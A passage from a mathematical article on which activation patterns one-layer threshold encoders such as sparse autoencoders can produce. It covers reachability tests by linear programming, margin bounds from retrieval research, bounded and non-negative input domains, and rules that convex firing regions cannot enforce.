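The cyclic construction works for arbitrarily large n, but its regions shrink as n grows. In the plane, the region where one latent fires alone is a triangle whose height is 1/cos(2π/n) − 1 times the threshold distance. This factor is 0.6 for seven latents and about 3 × 10^−8 for 24,576, which is less than the relative rounding error of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. An encoder using that arithmetic could not reliably produce the pattern, even though it is mathematically possible.

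Grivas, Vergari and Lopez explain the shrinkage for their evenly spaced version, which uses a truncated discrete Fourier transform as its weight matrix. The matrix has orthonormal columns, so the squares of its maximal minors add up to 1. As n grows, this total is spread over more minors, so many of them must become tiny. Because the rows all have equal length, a tiny minor means that some rows are nearly linearly dependent, and the hyperplanes then enclose narrow wedges.

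They partly overcome this by adding trainable columns with random initial weights. Extra columns never remove a pattern, because an input can be zero on the new coordinates and produce the same scores as before. In their measurements, adding 16 random columns noticeably enlarged the smallest regions.

### Checking one pattern with a linear programme

The linear programme that determines whether a pattern occurs can also measure how much room it has. Let y_i be +1 for each latent that should be on and −1 for each that should be off. The programme looks for an input x and the largest ε such that

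y_i·(w_i·x − t_i) ≥ ε·‖w_i‖ for every latent i.

The quantity (w_i·x − t_i)/‖w_i‖ is the signed distance from x to latent i's hyperplane, so the solution is the centre (called a Chebyshev centre) and radius of the largest ball that fits inside the pattern's region. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez used this programme with all thresholds at zero. It also applies directly to JumpReLU encoders, whose regions *SplInterp* (2025) describes with inequalities of the same form.

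Many regions are unbounded, so the programme also restricts each coordinate of x to lie between −10,000 and 10,000. The solver cannot detect balls with a radius below about 10^−8, so it may report a thinner region as empty. Checking 10,000 patterns took Grivas, Vergari and Lopez between 20 minutes and three hours on 50 processor threads. At that rate, checking 2^349 supports is impossible, but testing a list of interesting ones is practical. A support that has already appeared on real data is known to be reachable and needs no test.

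### What the multi-label classifiers could not output

Grivas, Vergari and Lopez applied the programme to their multi-label classifiers, in which each label corresponds to a latent. The datasets were MIMIC-III (hospital notes with diagnosis and procedure codes), BioASQ (biomedical abstracts with subject headings) and OpenImages (photographs labelled with the objects in them). They trained each classifier with several values of d, then checked whether any input could make it output each label combination in the test set. The table gives the median over three training runs, and k is the limit they set on the number of labels per item.

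| Dataset | n | k | Combinations tested | Reachable, d = 25 | d = 50 | d = 100 | d = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 8,921 | 80 | 3,371 | 229 | 1,515 | 3,137 | 3,370 |
| BioASQ | 20,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 880 | 6,498 | 9,951 | 10,000 |
| OpenImages | 8,933 | 50 | 10,000 | 2,758 | 8,439 | 9,997 | 10,000 |

At the largest d, 500 for MIMIC-III and 400 for the other two, every tested combination was reachable. Unreachable combinations first appeared at d = 200 for MIMIC-III and at d = 100 for the others.

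The theorem requires 2k + 1 columns, which is 161 for MIMIC-III and 101 for the other datasets. Most of the failures occurred with fewer columns than this, where no choice of weights could have produced every k-active combination. But a few were not caused by having too few columns. The MIMIC-III classifier with d = 50 could not output one combination of only seven codes. Fifteen columns are enough to produce every combination of seven if the rows are suitably arranged, but ordinary training did not arrange them that way.

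With the Fourier columns, the classifiers could output all but a handful of the tested combinations. This comparison favours them somewhat, because they have 2k + 1 fixed columns in addition to the d trainable ones. For example, a MIMIC-III classifier with 25 trainable columns has 186 in total. Their regions were also smaller. On BioASQ with 25 trainable columns, the solver found 9,995 of the 10,000 combinations, but only 8,174 of those had regions that could hold a ball of radius 1 within the limits on x. For the ordinary classifier with d = 100, the two figures were 9,951 and 9,950.

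### How much room can every sparse pattern have?

Research on search engines has since given a sharper answer to how many dimensions robust reach requires. Many search engines represent each document by a vector and score it by its dot product with a vector for the query. Documents correspond to latents, queries to inputs, and the set of relevant documents to the activation pattern. In this work all vectors have length 1. The margin m is the smallest distance between a score and the threshold, so moving a query by less than m doesn't change which documents it retrieves.

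Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on the margin. Suppose a search engine can retrieve every set of k documents, and let u_S and u_T be the queries for two different sets. Some document scores at least 2m higher than another on u_S and at least 2m lower than it on u_T. Because all the vectors have length 1, this forces the queries to be at least 2m apart. Balls of radius m around all C(n, k) queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + m. Comparing volumes gives

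C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/m)^d.

With n = 24,576 and k = 32, the inequality limits the margin to about 0.023 in 64 dimensions. In 768 dimensions it allows any margin up to 1, so it imposes no restriction.

Weller and colleagues also tested small cases by optimising the vectors directly, with no text involved. For k = 2, they increased the number of documents until the optimiser could no longer reach every pair. Reaching every pair among 100 documents required more than 18 dimensions. They took this as evidence that the real requirement is far above their theoretical bound, which is 4 dimensions for a margin of 0.1.

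Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training loss. Weller and colleagues had used InfoNCE, which compares the documents against one another for each query. With a sigmoid loss, which treats each pair of query and document as a separate yes-or-no question, the optimiser succeeded in close to 5 dimensions (2k + 1 for k = 2), almost regardless of the number of documents. The earlier failures therefore came largely from the training objective, not the geometry. Both experiments trained free vectors on small problems, so we can't infer from them what training an autoencoder with a reconstruction loss would produce.

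Bangachev and colleagues also determined how many dimensions a large margin requires. When k is a small fraction of n, no arrangement gives every k-active pattern a margin much above 1/(2√k), which is about 0.088 for k = 32. Dimensions on the order of k·log(n/k) are necessary and sufficient to come within a constant factor of this limit. For the GPT-2 example, k·log(n/k) is about 213. The theorem leaves the constant factor open, so it doesn't prove that 768 dimensions are enough, but that number is of the right order. With only 2k + 1 dimensions, Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee a margin of (2n)^(−2k)·(2k)^(−1/4), or about 10^−301 for this example, though the best possible margin could be larger.

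The proof depends on a quantitative version of the certificates in the previous section. When the thresholds are zero, we flip the sign of the row for every latent that should be off, then take all weighted averages of the resulting vectors. If one of these averages is the zero vector, its weights are a certificate that the pattern is impossible. Otherwise, the distance from the origin to the nearest average is the largest margin the pattern can have.

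### Rows placed at random

All these results concern the best possible arrangement. As a rough baseline for an undesigned encoder, suppose that its rows are random Gaussian vectors and all its latents share one positive threshold. When n is many times d, the origin almost certainly lies inside the convex hull of the rows, the smallest convex set that contains them all. If the rows in a set S are the corners of a face of this hull, some input gives the latents in S the same positive score and every other latent a lower one. Rescaling that input so that the top score is just above the threshold turns on exactly the latents in S.

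Donoho and Tanner calculated how large S can be in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (2005). In high dimensions, nearly all sets of up to about d/(2·log(n/d)) rows form faces, and with overwhelming probability every set of up to about d/(2e·log(n/d)) rows does. For d = 768 and n = 24,576, these formulas give about 111 and 41. Both formulas hold in the limit of large d, and the second converges slowly, so 41 is only a rough guide. Still, random rows in 768 dimensions should be able to produce nearly every support of size 32.

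Training can move rows away from this favourable arrangement. If one latent's row is the average of two others' and all three have the same threshold, that latent can never fire alone. Its score is the average of the other two scores, so whenever it exceeds the threshold, at least one of them does too. Running the linear programme once for each of the 24,576 latents would find every latent that cannot fire alone.

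## What changes when inputs are bounded in size or built from non-negative features?

If an encoder may receive any vector in R^d, two latents can exclude each other only if their rows are exactly opposite, and three latents can never all exclude one another. Real activations in a finite dataset have a maximum length, and under the superposition hypothesis each one is a sum of feature directions with non-negative coefficients. These restrictions shrink the input domain, so rules that fail on all of R^d can hold on the smaller domain.

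### Inputs of limited length

Suppose every input has length at most R. The inputs then fill a ball, and a latent with a positive threshold fires on a cap that its hyperplane cuts off from the ball. Two latents exclude each other if their caps don't overlap. (If the encoder first subtracts a vector c, the ball is centred on c, and R is the greatest distance of any input from c.)

Let w_1 and w_2 be unit rows at an angle θ, with the same threshold t ≥ 0. If both latents fire on x, then (w_1 + w_2)·x > 2t. The vector w_1 + w_2 has length 2·cos(θ/2), so this dot product is never more than 2R·cos(θ/2) on the ball. It reaches that value when x has length R and points midway between the rows, and there both scores equal R·cos(θ/2). The latents therefore exclude each other exactly when

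t ≥ R·cos(θ/2).

The table gives the lowest common threshold at which all the latents in a group exclude one another.

| Arrangement of unit rows | Dimensions | Latents | Lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| two opposite rows | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| three rows at 120 degrees | 2 | 3 | 0.5R |
| regular simplex (all angles equal) | 6 | 7 | 0.645R |
| orthogonal rows, with or without their opposites | d | up to 2d | 0.707R |
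| corners of an icosahedron | 3 | 12 | 0.851R |
| seven rows evenly spaced on a circle | 2 | 7 | 0.901R |
| corners of the 600-cell, a four-dimensional solid | 4 | 120 | 0.951R |

The seven weekday latents of the previous section had rows on a circle and a threshold of 1. According to the table, no two of them fire together on inputs of length up to 1.11, and each still fires on inputs slightly longer than 1 in its own direction. With six dimensions instead of two, their rows could form a regular simplex, and no two would fire together on inputs of length up to 1.55.

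A limit on input length also lets two latents exclude each other when their rows are not exactly opposite. On a ball of radius R, two latents whose rows have a cosine of −0.9 exclude each other if their common threshold is at least 0.224R. Many pairs of dense latents in trained autoencoders are at least this close to opposite, so whether they exclude each other depends on how their thresholds compare with the length of the longest activation.

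Latents with different thresholds have caps of different sizes. Seen from the centre of the ball, the cap of latent i has angular radius α_i = arccos(t_i/R). For positive thresholds, two latents can't both be active when θ ≥ α_1 + α_2. Latent 2 is active whenever latent 1 is if the first cap lies inside the second, which happens when θ + α_1 ≤ α_2.

When inputs are bounded, two mutually exclusive latents can both imply the same parent latent, which is impossible on R^d. For example, let R = 1, and suppose the latents for "st" and "sh" have rows 60 degrees apart and thresholds of 0.866. Each latent's cap then has a radius of 30 degrees, and the two caps touch without overlapping, so the latents exclude each other. If the latent for "s" has its row midway between them and a threshold of 0.5, its cap has a radius of 60 degrees and contains both of the others, so "st" and "sh" each imply "s".

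The certificates for rules on R^d extend to the ball, but the weighted sums of the rows in A and B no longer need to be equal. They may differ by a vector v, because v·x is at most R‖v‖ on the ball. The multipliers prove the rule if at least one multiplier on A is positive and the weighted sum of A's thresholds exceeds that of B's by at least R‖v‖.

### How many latents can exclude one another?

When all the latents share one threshold, their caps meet the surface of the ball in equal circular patches. The largest number of latents that can all exclude one another is therefore the largest number of such patches that fit on a sphere without overlapping. Mathematicians call the centres of the patches a spherical code, and they have long studied this packing problem.

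Robert Rankin settled the case of large patches in 1955. *Low frame coherence via zero-mean tensor embeddings* (Bodmann and Haas, 2017) restates his result in terms of cosines. Among any m unit vectors, some pair has a cosine of at least −1/(m − 1), and if m is greater than d + 1, some pair has a cosine of at least 0. To prove the first bound, note that the squared length of the sum of all m vectors is m plus the sum of the m(m − 1) cosines between ordered pairs. Since this can't be negative, the average cosine is at least −1/(m − 1).

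For the encoder, this means that m mutually exclusive latents need a threshold of at least

R·√((m − 2)/(2(m − 1))),

which the regular simplex achieves. Below 0.707R, no more than d + 1 latents can all exclude one another.

At exactly 0.707R the limit rises to 2d, which d orthogonal rows and their opposites attain. Harold Davenport and György Hajós posed this case as a problem, and Rankin was among several mathematicians who solved it. Böröczky, Böröczky and colleagues (2017), in *Stability of the simplex bound for packings by equal spherical caps*, give a short proof based on the polynomial ρ² + ρ, which is zero or negative for every cosine ρ between −1 and 0. The sum of ρ² + ρ over all ordered pairs of the m rows is at most 2m, because the m pairs of a row with itself contribute 2 each and the other pairs contribute zero or less. The cosines alone add up to the squared length of the sum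 of the rows, which is at least 0, and their squares add up to at least m²/d. Hence m²/d ≤ 2m, so m ≤ 2d.

Above 0.707R, the possible number of latents grows exponentially with the dimension. A simple argument shows why. Keep adding rows at angles of at least θ to all the earlier ones until no more fit. Every point on the sphere is then within an angle θ of some row, so patches of radius θ around the rows cover the sphere, and the number of rows is at least the sphere's area divided by the area of one patch. For large d this ratio is about

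√(2πd)·cos θ / sin^(d−1) θ.

Jenssen, Joos and Perkins (2018), in *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions*, improved this lower bound by a factor proportional to d. The best known upper bound is still exponentially larger, so nobody knows the true maximum for most angles.

In the GPT-2 example, with 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions, at most 1,536 latents can all exclude one another at a threshold of 0.707R. At about 0.756R, all 24,576 can, and at 0.866R, where θ is 60 degrees, even the simple bound exceeds 10^49. Randomly placed rows would probably also let all 24,576 latents exclude one another at a threshold of around 0.78R, because random directions in 768 dimensions are all close to orthogonal.

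### High thresholds silence latents that should fire

Such an encoder would turn on at most one latent per input, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs dozens. A designer would want latents to exclude each other only within certain groups, such as the days of the week, and to fire together across groups, which high thresholds make difficult.

Suppose an input of length R mixes k orthogonal features in equal amounts, so that it equals (R/√k)(f_1 + ... + f_k), where each f_j is a unit vector. A latent whose row is f_1 scores R/√k, because the other features use up part of the length, and it fires only if its threshold is below that score. To never fire on the same input, two latents with orthogonal rows need a threshold of at least R/√2. At that threshold, neither latent fires on an input that mixes its feature equally with even one other.

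Arranging the rows as a simplex helps very little. Three mutually exclusive latents need a threshold of at least 0.5R, so each can fire on an equal mixture of at most three features. With four or more such latents, the limit is two features. A Monday latent that excludes the other six days this way could fire when one other feature of equal size is present, perhaps the month, but not when two are.

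Only pairs of latents avoid this limit. Two latents can exclude each other and still fire on equal mixtures of k features if the cosine between their rows is below 2/k − 1, which is −0.9375 for k = 32. Bounding the input's length makes exclusions possible between latents that are nearly opposite, or between latents that dominate the input whenever they fire. It does little to make them possible among several latents that each represent a small part of the input.

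High thresholds also leave most of the domain with no active latent. In 768 dimensions, a latent with threshold 0.707R fires on about 10^−117 of the sphere of radius R. This figure does not predict how often the latent would fire on real activations, which are far from evenly spread over the sphere, but an encoder with these thresholds would have active latents only for data very close to its rows.

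### Inputs built from non-negative features

Now drop the limit on length and suppose that every input is a sum

x = a_1 f_1 + ... + a_m f_m,

where f_1, ..., f_m are fixed feature directions and the amounts a_j are zero or positive. The score of latent i is the sum of a_j·(w_i·f_j) over all features. Each number w_i·f_j is the weight of feature j on latent i. A feature with a positive weight excites the latent, and one with a negative weight inhibits it.

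If the features are linearly independent, a designer can give them any weights. We can then treat the list of amounts, rather than x, as the input. This list can be any vector in the non-negative orthant, the set of vectors with no negative coordinates, which is a quarter of the plane when m = 2 and an eighth of space when m = 3. Itskov and colleagues mention the orthant as a usual domain for one-layer networks in neuroscience, where the inputs are firing rates and cannot be negative.

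For a certificate on the orthant, the weighted sum of A's rows need only be no greater than that of B's rows in every coordinate, rather than equal to it, because multiplying by non-negative amounts preserves the inequality. The condition on the thresholds stays the same. Every rule on the orthant has such a certificate, because requiring each amount to be at least 0 only adds m linear inequalities, which Motzkin's theorem also covers.

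Three latents can now exclude one another without high thresholds. Give them the rows

(1, −3, −3), (−3, 1, −3) and (−3, −3, 1)

and a threshold of 1/2 each. The input (1, 0, 0) gives the first latent a score of 1 and the other two −3, so each latent can fire. The first two rows add up to (−2, −2, −6), so on any non-negative input the first two scores add up to zero or less, and they cannot both exceed 1/2. The same holds for the other pairs.

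No two of these latents can fire together in the orthant, even though the rows in each pair point slightly towards each other, with a cosine of 3/19, or about 0.16. Their firing regions overlap only outside the orthant. For example, the input (0, 0, −1) gives both of the first two latents a score of 3.

Whether two latents exclude each other depends on the product of their inhibitory weights. For rows (1, −p) and (−q, 1), with p and q non-negative and both thresholds positive, both scores are positive when the ratio of the first amount to the second lies between p and 1/q. If pq is less than 1, such a ratio exists, and a large enough input with that ratio switches on both latents. If pq is at least 1, the latents exclude each other. One latent can be inhibited much more strongly than the other, but exclusion requires both weights to be nonzero.

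When an encoder's rows equal the feature directions, two unit features with cosine ρ each have weight ρ on the other's latent, so pq = ρ². This is less than 1 unless the features are identical or exactly opposite. An encoder therefore needs rows that differ from the feature directions for one latent to exclude another by inhibition. Sparse autoencoders allow this because their encoder and decoder usually have separate weights.

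For the days of the week, the Monday latent's row could be Monday's feature direction minus the directions of the other six days. If all the features are orthogonal, unrelated features in the input, such as a month or a language, add nothing to the latent's score. So unlike a latent that relies on a high threshold, the Monday latent can fire alongside any number of them. But it fires only if the amount of Monday exceeds the combined amount of the other days by more than the threshold. When an input contains Monday and Tuesday equally, perhaps from a sentence that compares the two, neither day's latent fires.

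Limiting the amount of each feature reduces the inhibition needed. If no amount is greater than 1 and the thresholds are 0.5, weights of −0.5 are enough. When both features are fully present, each latent scores exactly 0.5 and stays off.

### Implication by summation

Non-negative features also make it easy to ensure that whenever one latent fires, another does too. Suppose one latent has row (1, 0), another has row (1, 1), and both have threshold t. If the first fires, then a_1 > t, and adding a_2 ≥ 0 keeps the total above t, so the second fires too. This implication fails if inputs can be negative. With t = 1, for example, the input (2, −2) activates only the first latent. In general, for non-negative inputs, one latent firing implies that another fires if the first latent's row is no greater than the second's in any coordinate and its threshold is no lower.

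A latent with row (0, 1) also implies the one with row (1, 1), so two children can have the same parent. With rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) instead, the children never fire together, and the parent still fires whenever either child does.

This extends to a tree of any size, so one layer of independent thresholds can enforce a complete hierarchy on the orthant. Each of the most specific concepts, the leaves of the tree, has its own feature. Every concept's latent has a weight of +1 on the leaves below it (or on its own feature, if it is a leaf) and −1 on all other leaves, and all latents share the same positive threshold. A child's row is then no greater than its parent's in any coordinate, so the child implies the parent. The rows of two concepts on separate branches add up to zero or less in every coordinate, so the concepts exclude each other.

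Training may not produce such a hierarchy, even when the features allow it. In the example with two features, suppose the second is present on words that begin with "st" and the first on all other words that begin with "s". A latent for "s" with row (1, 1) fires on both. With row (1, −1), it would fire only on the other "s" words, leaving "st" to the more specific latent. Researchers call this failure feature absorption. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the sparsity penalty, which is larger when both parent and child are active than when only the child is. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of optimal sparse codes. In its analysis, a hierarchy is unstable unless the parent and child directions align perfectly, and absorption removes the instability by making parent and child mutually exclusive features.

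### Any list of maximal patterns is possible

The inhibition example is a small case of a general construction by Giusti and Itskov. Neuroscientists had proposed that connections among the neurons of one layer serve to restrict which of them fire together. If so, a layer without such connections should be unable to produce some codes. Giusti and Itskov found such codes, but many of them differ from a producible code by only one neuron in one pattern. Brain recordings often miss a neuron's activity, so the two codes would be hard to tell apart in an experiment.

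They therefore kept only the maximal patterns, those not contained in any larger pattern in the code, and asked which lists of maximal patterns a one-layer network can produce on the non-negative orthant. They found that it can produce any list in which no pattern contains another. They called this a no-go theorem because it means no one can infer connections within a layer from the maximal patterns alone. Curto expresses the same result in terms of simplicial complexes, which are collections of sets that include every subset of each member.

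The network has one input for each maximal pattern. Latent i has weight +1 on the inputs whose patterns contain it and −n on the others, where n is the number of latents. Every threshold is 1/2. The claim is that a group of latents can fire together exactly when some maximal pattern contains all of them.

If a maximal pattern contains the group, setting that pattern's input to 1 and all others to 0 gives every latent in the group a score of 1, so they all fire. If no maximal pattern contains the whole group of g latents, each input inhibits at least one of them. One unit of any input then changes the sum of the group's scores by at most (g − 1) − n, which is negative because g is at most n. The sum is therefore never positive, so the g latents cannot all fire together, which would require a sum greater than g/2.

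Giusti and Itskov give an example with six latents and the maximal patterns {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}. The construction with one input per pattern gives the following weights for this example.

| Latent | Input for {1, 2, 3} | Input for {2, 3, 4} | Input for {2, 5, 6} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −6 | −6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −6 |
| 4 | −6 | 1 | −6 |
| 5 | −6 | −6 | 1 |
| 6 | −6 | −6 | 1 |

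With these weights, some latents also fire only when others do. Latent 1's row is no greater than latent 3's in any column, and latent 3's is no greater than latent 2's, so latent 1 fires only when latent 3 does, and latent 3 fires only when latent 2 does. Latents 5 and 6 have the same row and always fire together. This happens because every maximal pattern that contains latent 1 also contains latent 3, and every maximal pattern that contains latent 5 also contains latent 6.

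The version that Giusti and Itskov describe, which follows a 1970 construction by Branko Grünbaum, avoids these implications. It adds a private input for each latent that is not the only common member of any group of maximal patterns. In the example, latent 2 is the only common member of all three patterns, so the other five latents each get a private input, making eight inputs in total. A private input excites its own latent and inhibits the others, so that latent can fire alone. The maximal patterns stay the same, so a designer can include or omit the private inputs depending on which implications they want.

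The theorem's construction needs many inputs. With 768 independent features, it handles at most 768 maximal patterns, and fewer if some latents need private inputs. Covering every set of 32 latents out of 24,576 would require about 2^349 inputs. A different construction often needs far fewer. For example, seven latents for days and twelve for months, with exclusions only within each group, have 84 maximal patterns, each a day and a month. Treating the groups separately takes 19 inputs, one for each latent.

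The theorem guarantees nothing about the smaller patterns. Giusti and Itskov could ignore these because neural recordings are noisy. But an autoencoder's activations can be read exactly, so its smaller patterns matter, and some of them occur whatever the weights are.

### Exclusion needs features that excite some latents and inhibit others

A neuron in the brain typically either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits all of them, a regularity known as Dale's law. Giusti and Itskov show that a one-layer network whose inputs obey this law has exactly one maximal pattern. Setting every inhibitory input to zero and raising the excitatory ones far enough makes every latent that receives any excitation fire. All the latents that can ever fire are then on together, so no two of them are mutually exclusive.

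An exclusion on the orthant therefore requires at least one feature that excites some latents and inhibits others. Implications do not require such a feature, as the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) show. A second layer can get around Dale's law, because an excitatory input can inhibit a latent indirectly by exciting an inhibitory neuron in between. Sparse autoencoders don't need this workaround, because their design doesn't restrict the signs of the encoder's weights.

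The same reasoning limits the number of mutually exclusive latents. A latent with a non-negative threshold can fire only if some feature excites it, and a large enough amount of one feature switches on every latent it excites. Mutually exclusive latents therefore can't share a feature that excites them, so there can be at most one such latent per feature.

### More features than dimensions

Some exclusions hold even when the features are linearly dependent. For example, features for the seven days of the week can fit in three dimensions as (cos φ, sin φ, 1), with evenly spaced angles φ. If each day's latent has the row (cos φ, sin φ, −0.812) and a positive threshold, its weight is 0.188 on its own day's feature, −0.188 on the neighbouring days' features, and more negative on the rest. For any two latents, the two weights on each feature add up to zero or less (before rounding), so no two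 of the seven latents can be active together on any non-negative combination of the features.

The third coordinate is essential because, without it, the seven directions point all the way around a circle and their non-negative combinations fill the plane. Every vector is then a possible input, so the strict limits for R^d apply again.

Superposition makes it likely that non-negative combinations of the features fill R^d. They do so unless all the features lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. For m random directions, the probability of that is Cover's count of patterns for m latents without thresholds, divided by 2^m. It is 1/2 when m = 2d and falls quickly as m grows further. With 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, it is practically zero. A language model's features are not random and might all share a positive component along some direction, but if they do not,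 non-negativity alone does not restrict the inputs.

The remaining constraint is that few features are present at once. Suppose at most k features occur together, each in an amount of at most M, and each unrelated feature has a weight of at most δ on the day latents. If the days are orthogonal and inhibit one another as above, unrelated features can raise a day latent's score by at most kδM, so the exclusions hold whenever the threshold is at least kδM. With k = 32, M = 1 and a threshold of 1/2, this condition requires δ to be at most about 0.016. The row for Monday has length √7, and its dot product with a random unit vector in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.1 in size, and may be positive or negative. Among thousands of such features, some sets of 32 would push two day latents over their thresholds together, but if the data contain no such combination, the exclusion is an inherited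 rule.

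## Which rules can no set of independent thresholds enforce?

Many rules that cannot be enforced on all of R^d become possible when the inputs are limited to a ball or to non-negative mixtures of features. Some combinations of rules stay impossible on all of these domains because the domains are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two inputs stays in the domain. We let the domain X be any open convex set, such as R^d itself, the inside of a ball, or the vectors whose coordinates are all positive. (A set is open if it contains a small ball around each of its points.) We write 12 for the pattern in which only latents 1 and 2 are on, and "none" for the pattern in which every latent is off.

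### A parent with exactly one active child

Giusti and Itskov describe a code with three latents as perhaps the simplest one that convex firing regions cannot produce. In its five patterns, no latent fires, latent 2 fires alone, latent 3 fires alone, latents 1 and 2 fire together, or latents 1 and 3 fire together. Curto gives a short proof. Whenever latent 1 fires, exactly one of the other two also fires, so latent 1's firing region consists of a part where latent 2 fires and a part where latent 3 fires. The two parts are open, nonempty and disjoint. But a convex region is connected, so it cannot be split this way.

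We can also see the problem by moving in a straight line from an input with pattern 12 to one with pattern 13. Latent 1 stays on the whole way. When latent 2's score first falls to its threshold, latent 2 is off, so latent 3 must be on. Latent 3's score is then strictly above its threshold, so latent 3 was already on slightly earlier, while latent 2 was still on.

The proof uses only that 12 and 13 occur and that 1 and 123 do not, so it applies to any parent latent whose two children are exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of them fires whenever the parent does. For example, a latent for names of days might have one child for working days and another for the weekend. If each child also fires only when the parent does, the code contains only the empty pattern, 12 and 13, which is also impossible.

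The hierarchy in the previous section avoids this problem because its children are not exhaustive. In its two-child example, equal amounts of both features give each child a score of 0, so a large enough input activates the parent alone. Counting a concept as present only when every latent in a group fires would not help, because the region where they all fire is an intersection of halfspaces, which is also convex.

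### Two children can share a boundary, but three cannot

Two children can come very close to being exclusive and exhaustive if their boundaries coincide. Suppose latent 3's row and threshold are the negatives of latent 2's, so that w_3 = −w_2 and t_3 = −t_2. Latent 2 then fires on one side of the hyperplane w_2·x = t_2 and latent 3 on the other. The parent fires alone only on the hyperplane, which has zero volume. This arrangement is fragile because changing either threshold alone opens a gap between the children or makes them overlap.

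With three or more children, even this is impossible. More generally, if for every input in X, except perhaps a set of zero volume, exactly one of m latents fires, and each latent fires somewhere in X, then m is at most 2.

To prove this, take an input x on which latent 1 fires and an input y on which latent 2 fires. Every other latent is off at both x and y. The inputs on which a latent is off form a convex set, so these other latents are off on the whole segment from x to y. Along the segment, latent 1 switches off and latent 2 switches on. Latent 2 cannot switch on before latent 1 switches off, because the two firing regions would then overlap in a set of positive volume.

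There can't be a gap between the two switches either. The other latents' scores are strictly below their thresholds at x and y, since otherwise a tiny move would switch one of them on while latent 1 or latent 2 was still firing. The scores are linear, so they are also below threshold everywhere between x and y. In a gap, all m latents would therefore be off, and they would stay off on all nearby inputs, which again have positive volume. So both switches happen at the same point, whichever x and y we choose. Moving x and y slightly traces out a patch of latent 1's hyperplane that also lies in latent 2's, so the two hyperplanes are the same. Latents 1 and 2 fire on opposite sides of this hyperplane and fill the domain, leaving no region for a third latent.

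A parent's firing region inside X is also an open convex set, so the result still applies when that region replaces X. Independent thresholds can therefore give a parent at most two exclusive and exhaustive children, so a latent for names of days cannot have seven such children, one for each day.

### The single-flip test

The same movement along a line gives a test for whole codes. Suppose a code contains patterns P and Q, and we move in a straight line from an input that produces P to one that produces Q. The line crosses each latent's hyperplane at most once, so a latent with the same state at both ends never changes, and a latent on which P and Q differ changes exactly once. If the hyperplanes are in general position, we can choose the two inputs so that the line crosses one hyperplane at a time. The code must then contain a chain of patterns from P to Q that flips only the latents on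 which they differ, one at a time and once each.

An encoder in general position on a convex domain cannot produce a code if some pair of its patterns has no chain between them that stays in the code and flips each latent on which they differ exactly once, one at a time. We can test a code by checking, for every ordered pair of distinct patterns P and Q, that flipping some latent in P on which the two differ gives another pattern in the code. If every pair passes, repeating this step produces a chain from any P to any Q. A code with 1,000 patterns has about a million ordered pairs to check.

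Kunin and colleagues describe the same property in terms of oriented matroids. They draw a graph with a vertex for each region and an edge between regions that differ in one sign. Every shortest path between two regions on the same side of a hyperplane then stays on that side.

The code with patterns none, 2, 3, 12 and 13 has no chain between 12 and 13. These two patterns differ in latents 2 and 3, so a chain would have to pass through 1 or 123, and the code contains neither. Several other natural rules fail in the same way.

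| Rule | Two patterns that obey it | Patterns between them, all forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one of three latents fires | 1 and 2 | none, 12 |
| an even number of latents fire | none and 12 | 1, 2 |
| three latents fire only as a block | none and 123 | 1, 2, 3, 12, 13, 23 |
| 1 fires exactly when 2 or 3 does | none and 12 | 1, 2 |
| 1 fires exactly when 2 and 3 both do | 2 and 123 | 12, 23 |

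The fourth rule is that a parent fires exactly when at least one of its children does. Independent thresholds cannot enforce it, even if the children may fire together. As an input moves into the parent's region, either the parent switches on before any child or a child switches on before the parent, and both break the rule.

Every rule in the table determines one latent's state from the states of the others. An encoder in general position cannot enforce such a rule for a latent that is on for some inputs and off for others. Any chain from a pattern with the latent on to a pattern with it off must flip the latent at some step, and the patterns just before and after that step agree on all the other latents. Error-correcting codes keep valid patterns at least two flips apart, so an encoder in general position cannot produce a code with more than one pattern.

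If all boundaries are distinct, independent thresholds cannot enforce "exactly k latents fire" for any k, unless only one pattern ever occurs, because each flip changes the number of active latents by one. If boundaries coincide, crossing a shared hyperplane flips every latent that has it as a boundary, and the total stays at k only if as many latents switch on as off. Apart from latents that never change, the encoder must therefore consist of pairs with opposite rows and thresholds. With k such pairs and no other latents, exactly k latents are on for every input that lies on no boundary. A TopK encoder can keep k latents active without such pairs because it compares the latents' values to select which ones fire.

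### Exclusive latents need a silent zone

If two latents exclude each other and do not share a boundary, some inputs activate neither. On a straight line from an input that activates the first to one that activates the second, the first switches off before the second switches on. Any other latents that are on at both ends stay on in between, so if a set of other latents can be on with the first and can also be on with the second, it can be on when both are off.

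The weekday latents from the previous section show how large this zone can be. Each scores its own day's amount minus the total of the other six. If each has a threshold of 1/2 and the input changes gradually from one unit of Monday to one unit of Tuesday, each of those two days' latents fires only while its day makes up more than 75% of the input. The encoder therefore registers neither day during the middle half of the change.

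Lower thresholds shorten this stretch. At a threshold of zero, only the halfway point between Monday and Tuesday is silent. But with three days, the mixtures whose amounts add up to 1 form a triangle, and each latent fires only in the corner where its day makes up more than half of the total. The silent zone is the smaller triangle in the middle, which has a quarter of the area. For mixtures of all seven days, each of the seven corners has 1/64 of the volume, so the silent zone takes up 57/64, or about 89%. Thresholds below zero would shrink the silent zone further, but Monday's and Tuesday's latents would then both fire on equal mixtures of the two.

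These volumes assume that every mixture is equally likely. If real inputs rarely mix two days, few of them fall in the silent zone, and the encoder may inherit the rule "exactly one day fires" from the data.

### Rules that would leave a hole

Some impossible codes pass the single-flip test. Suppose latent 1 is a parent with children 2, 3 and 4. Any two children can fire together, but all three never do, and the parent never fires without a child. While the parent is on, the possible patterns are 12, 13, 14, 123, 124 and 134. We can get from any of these to any other through allowed patterns by flipping each differing latent once, so they pass the test.

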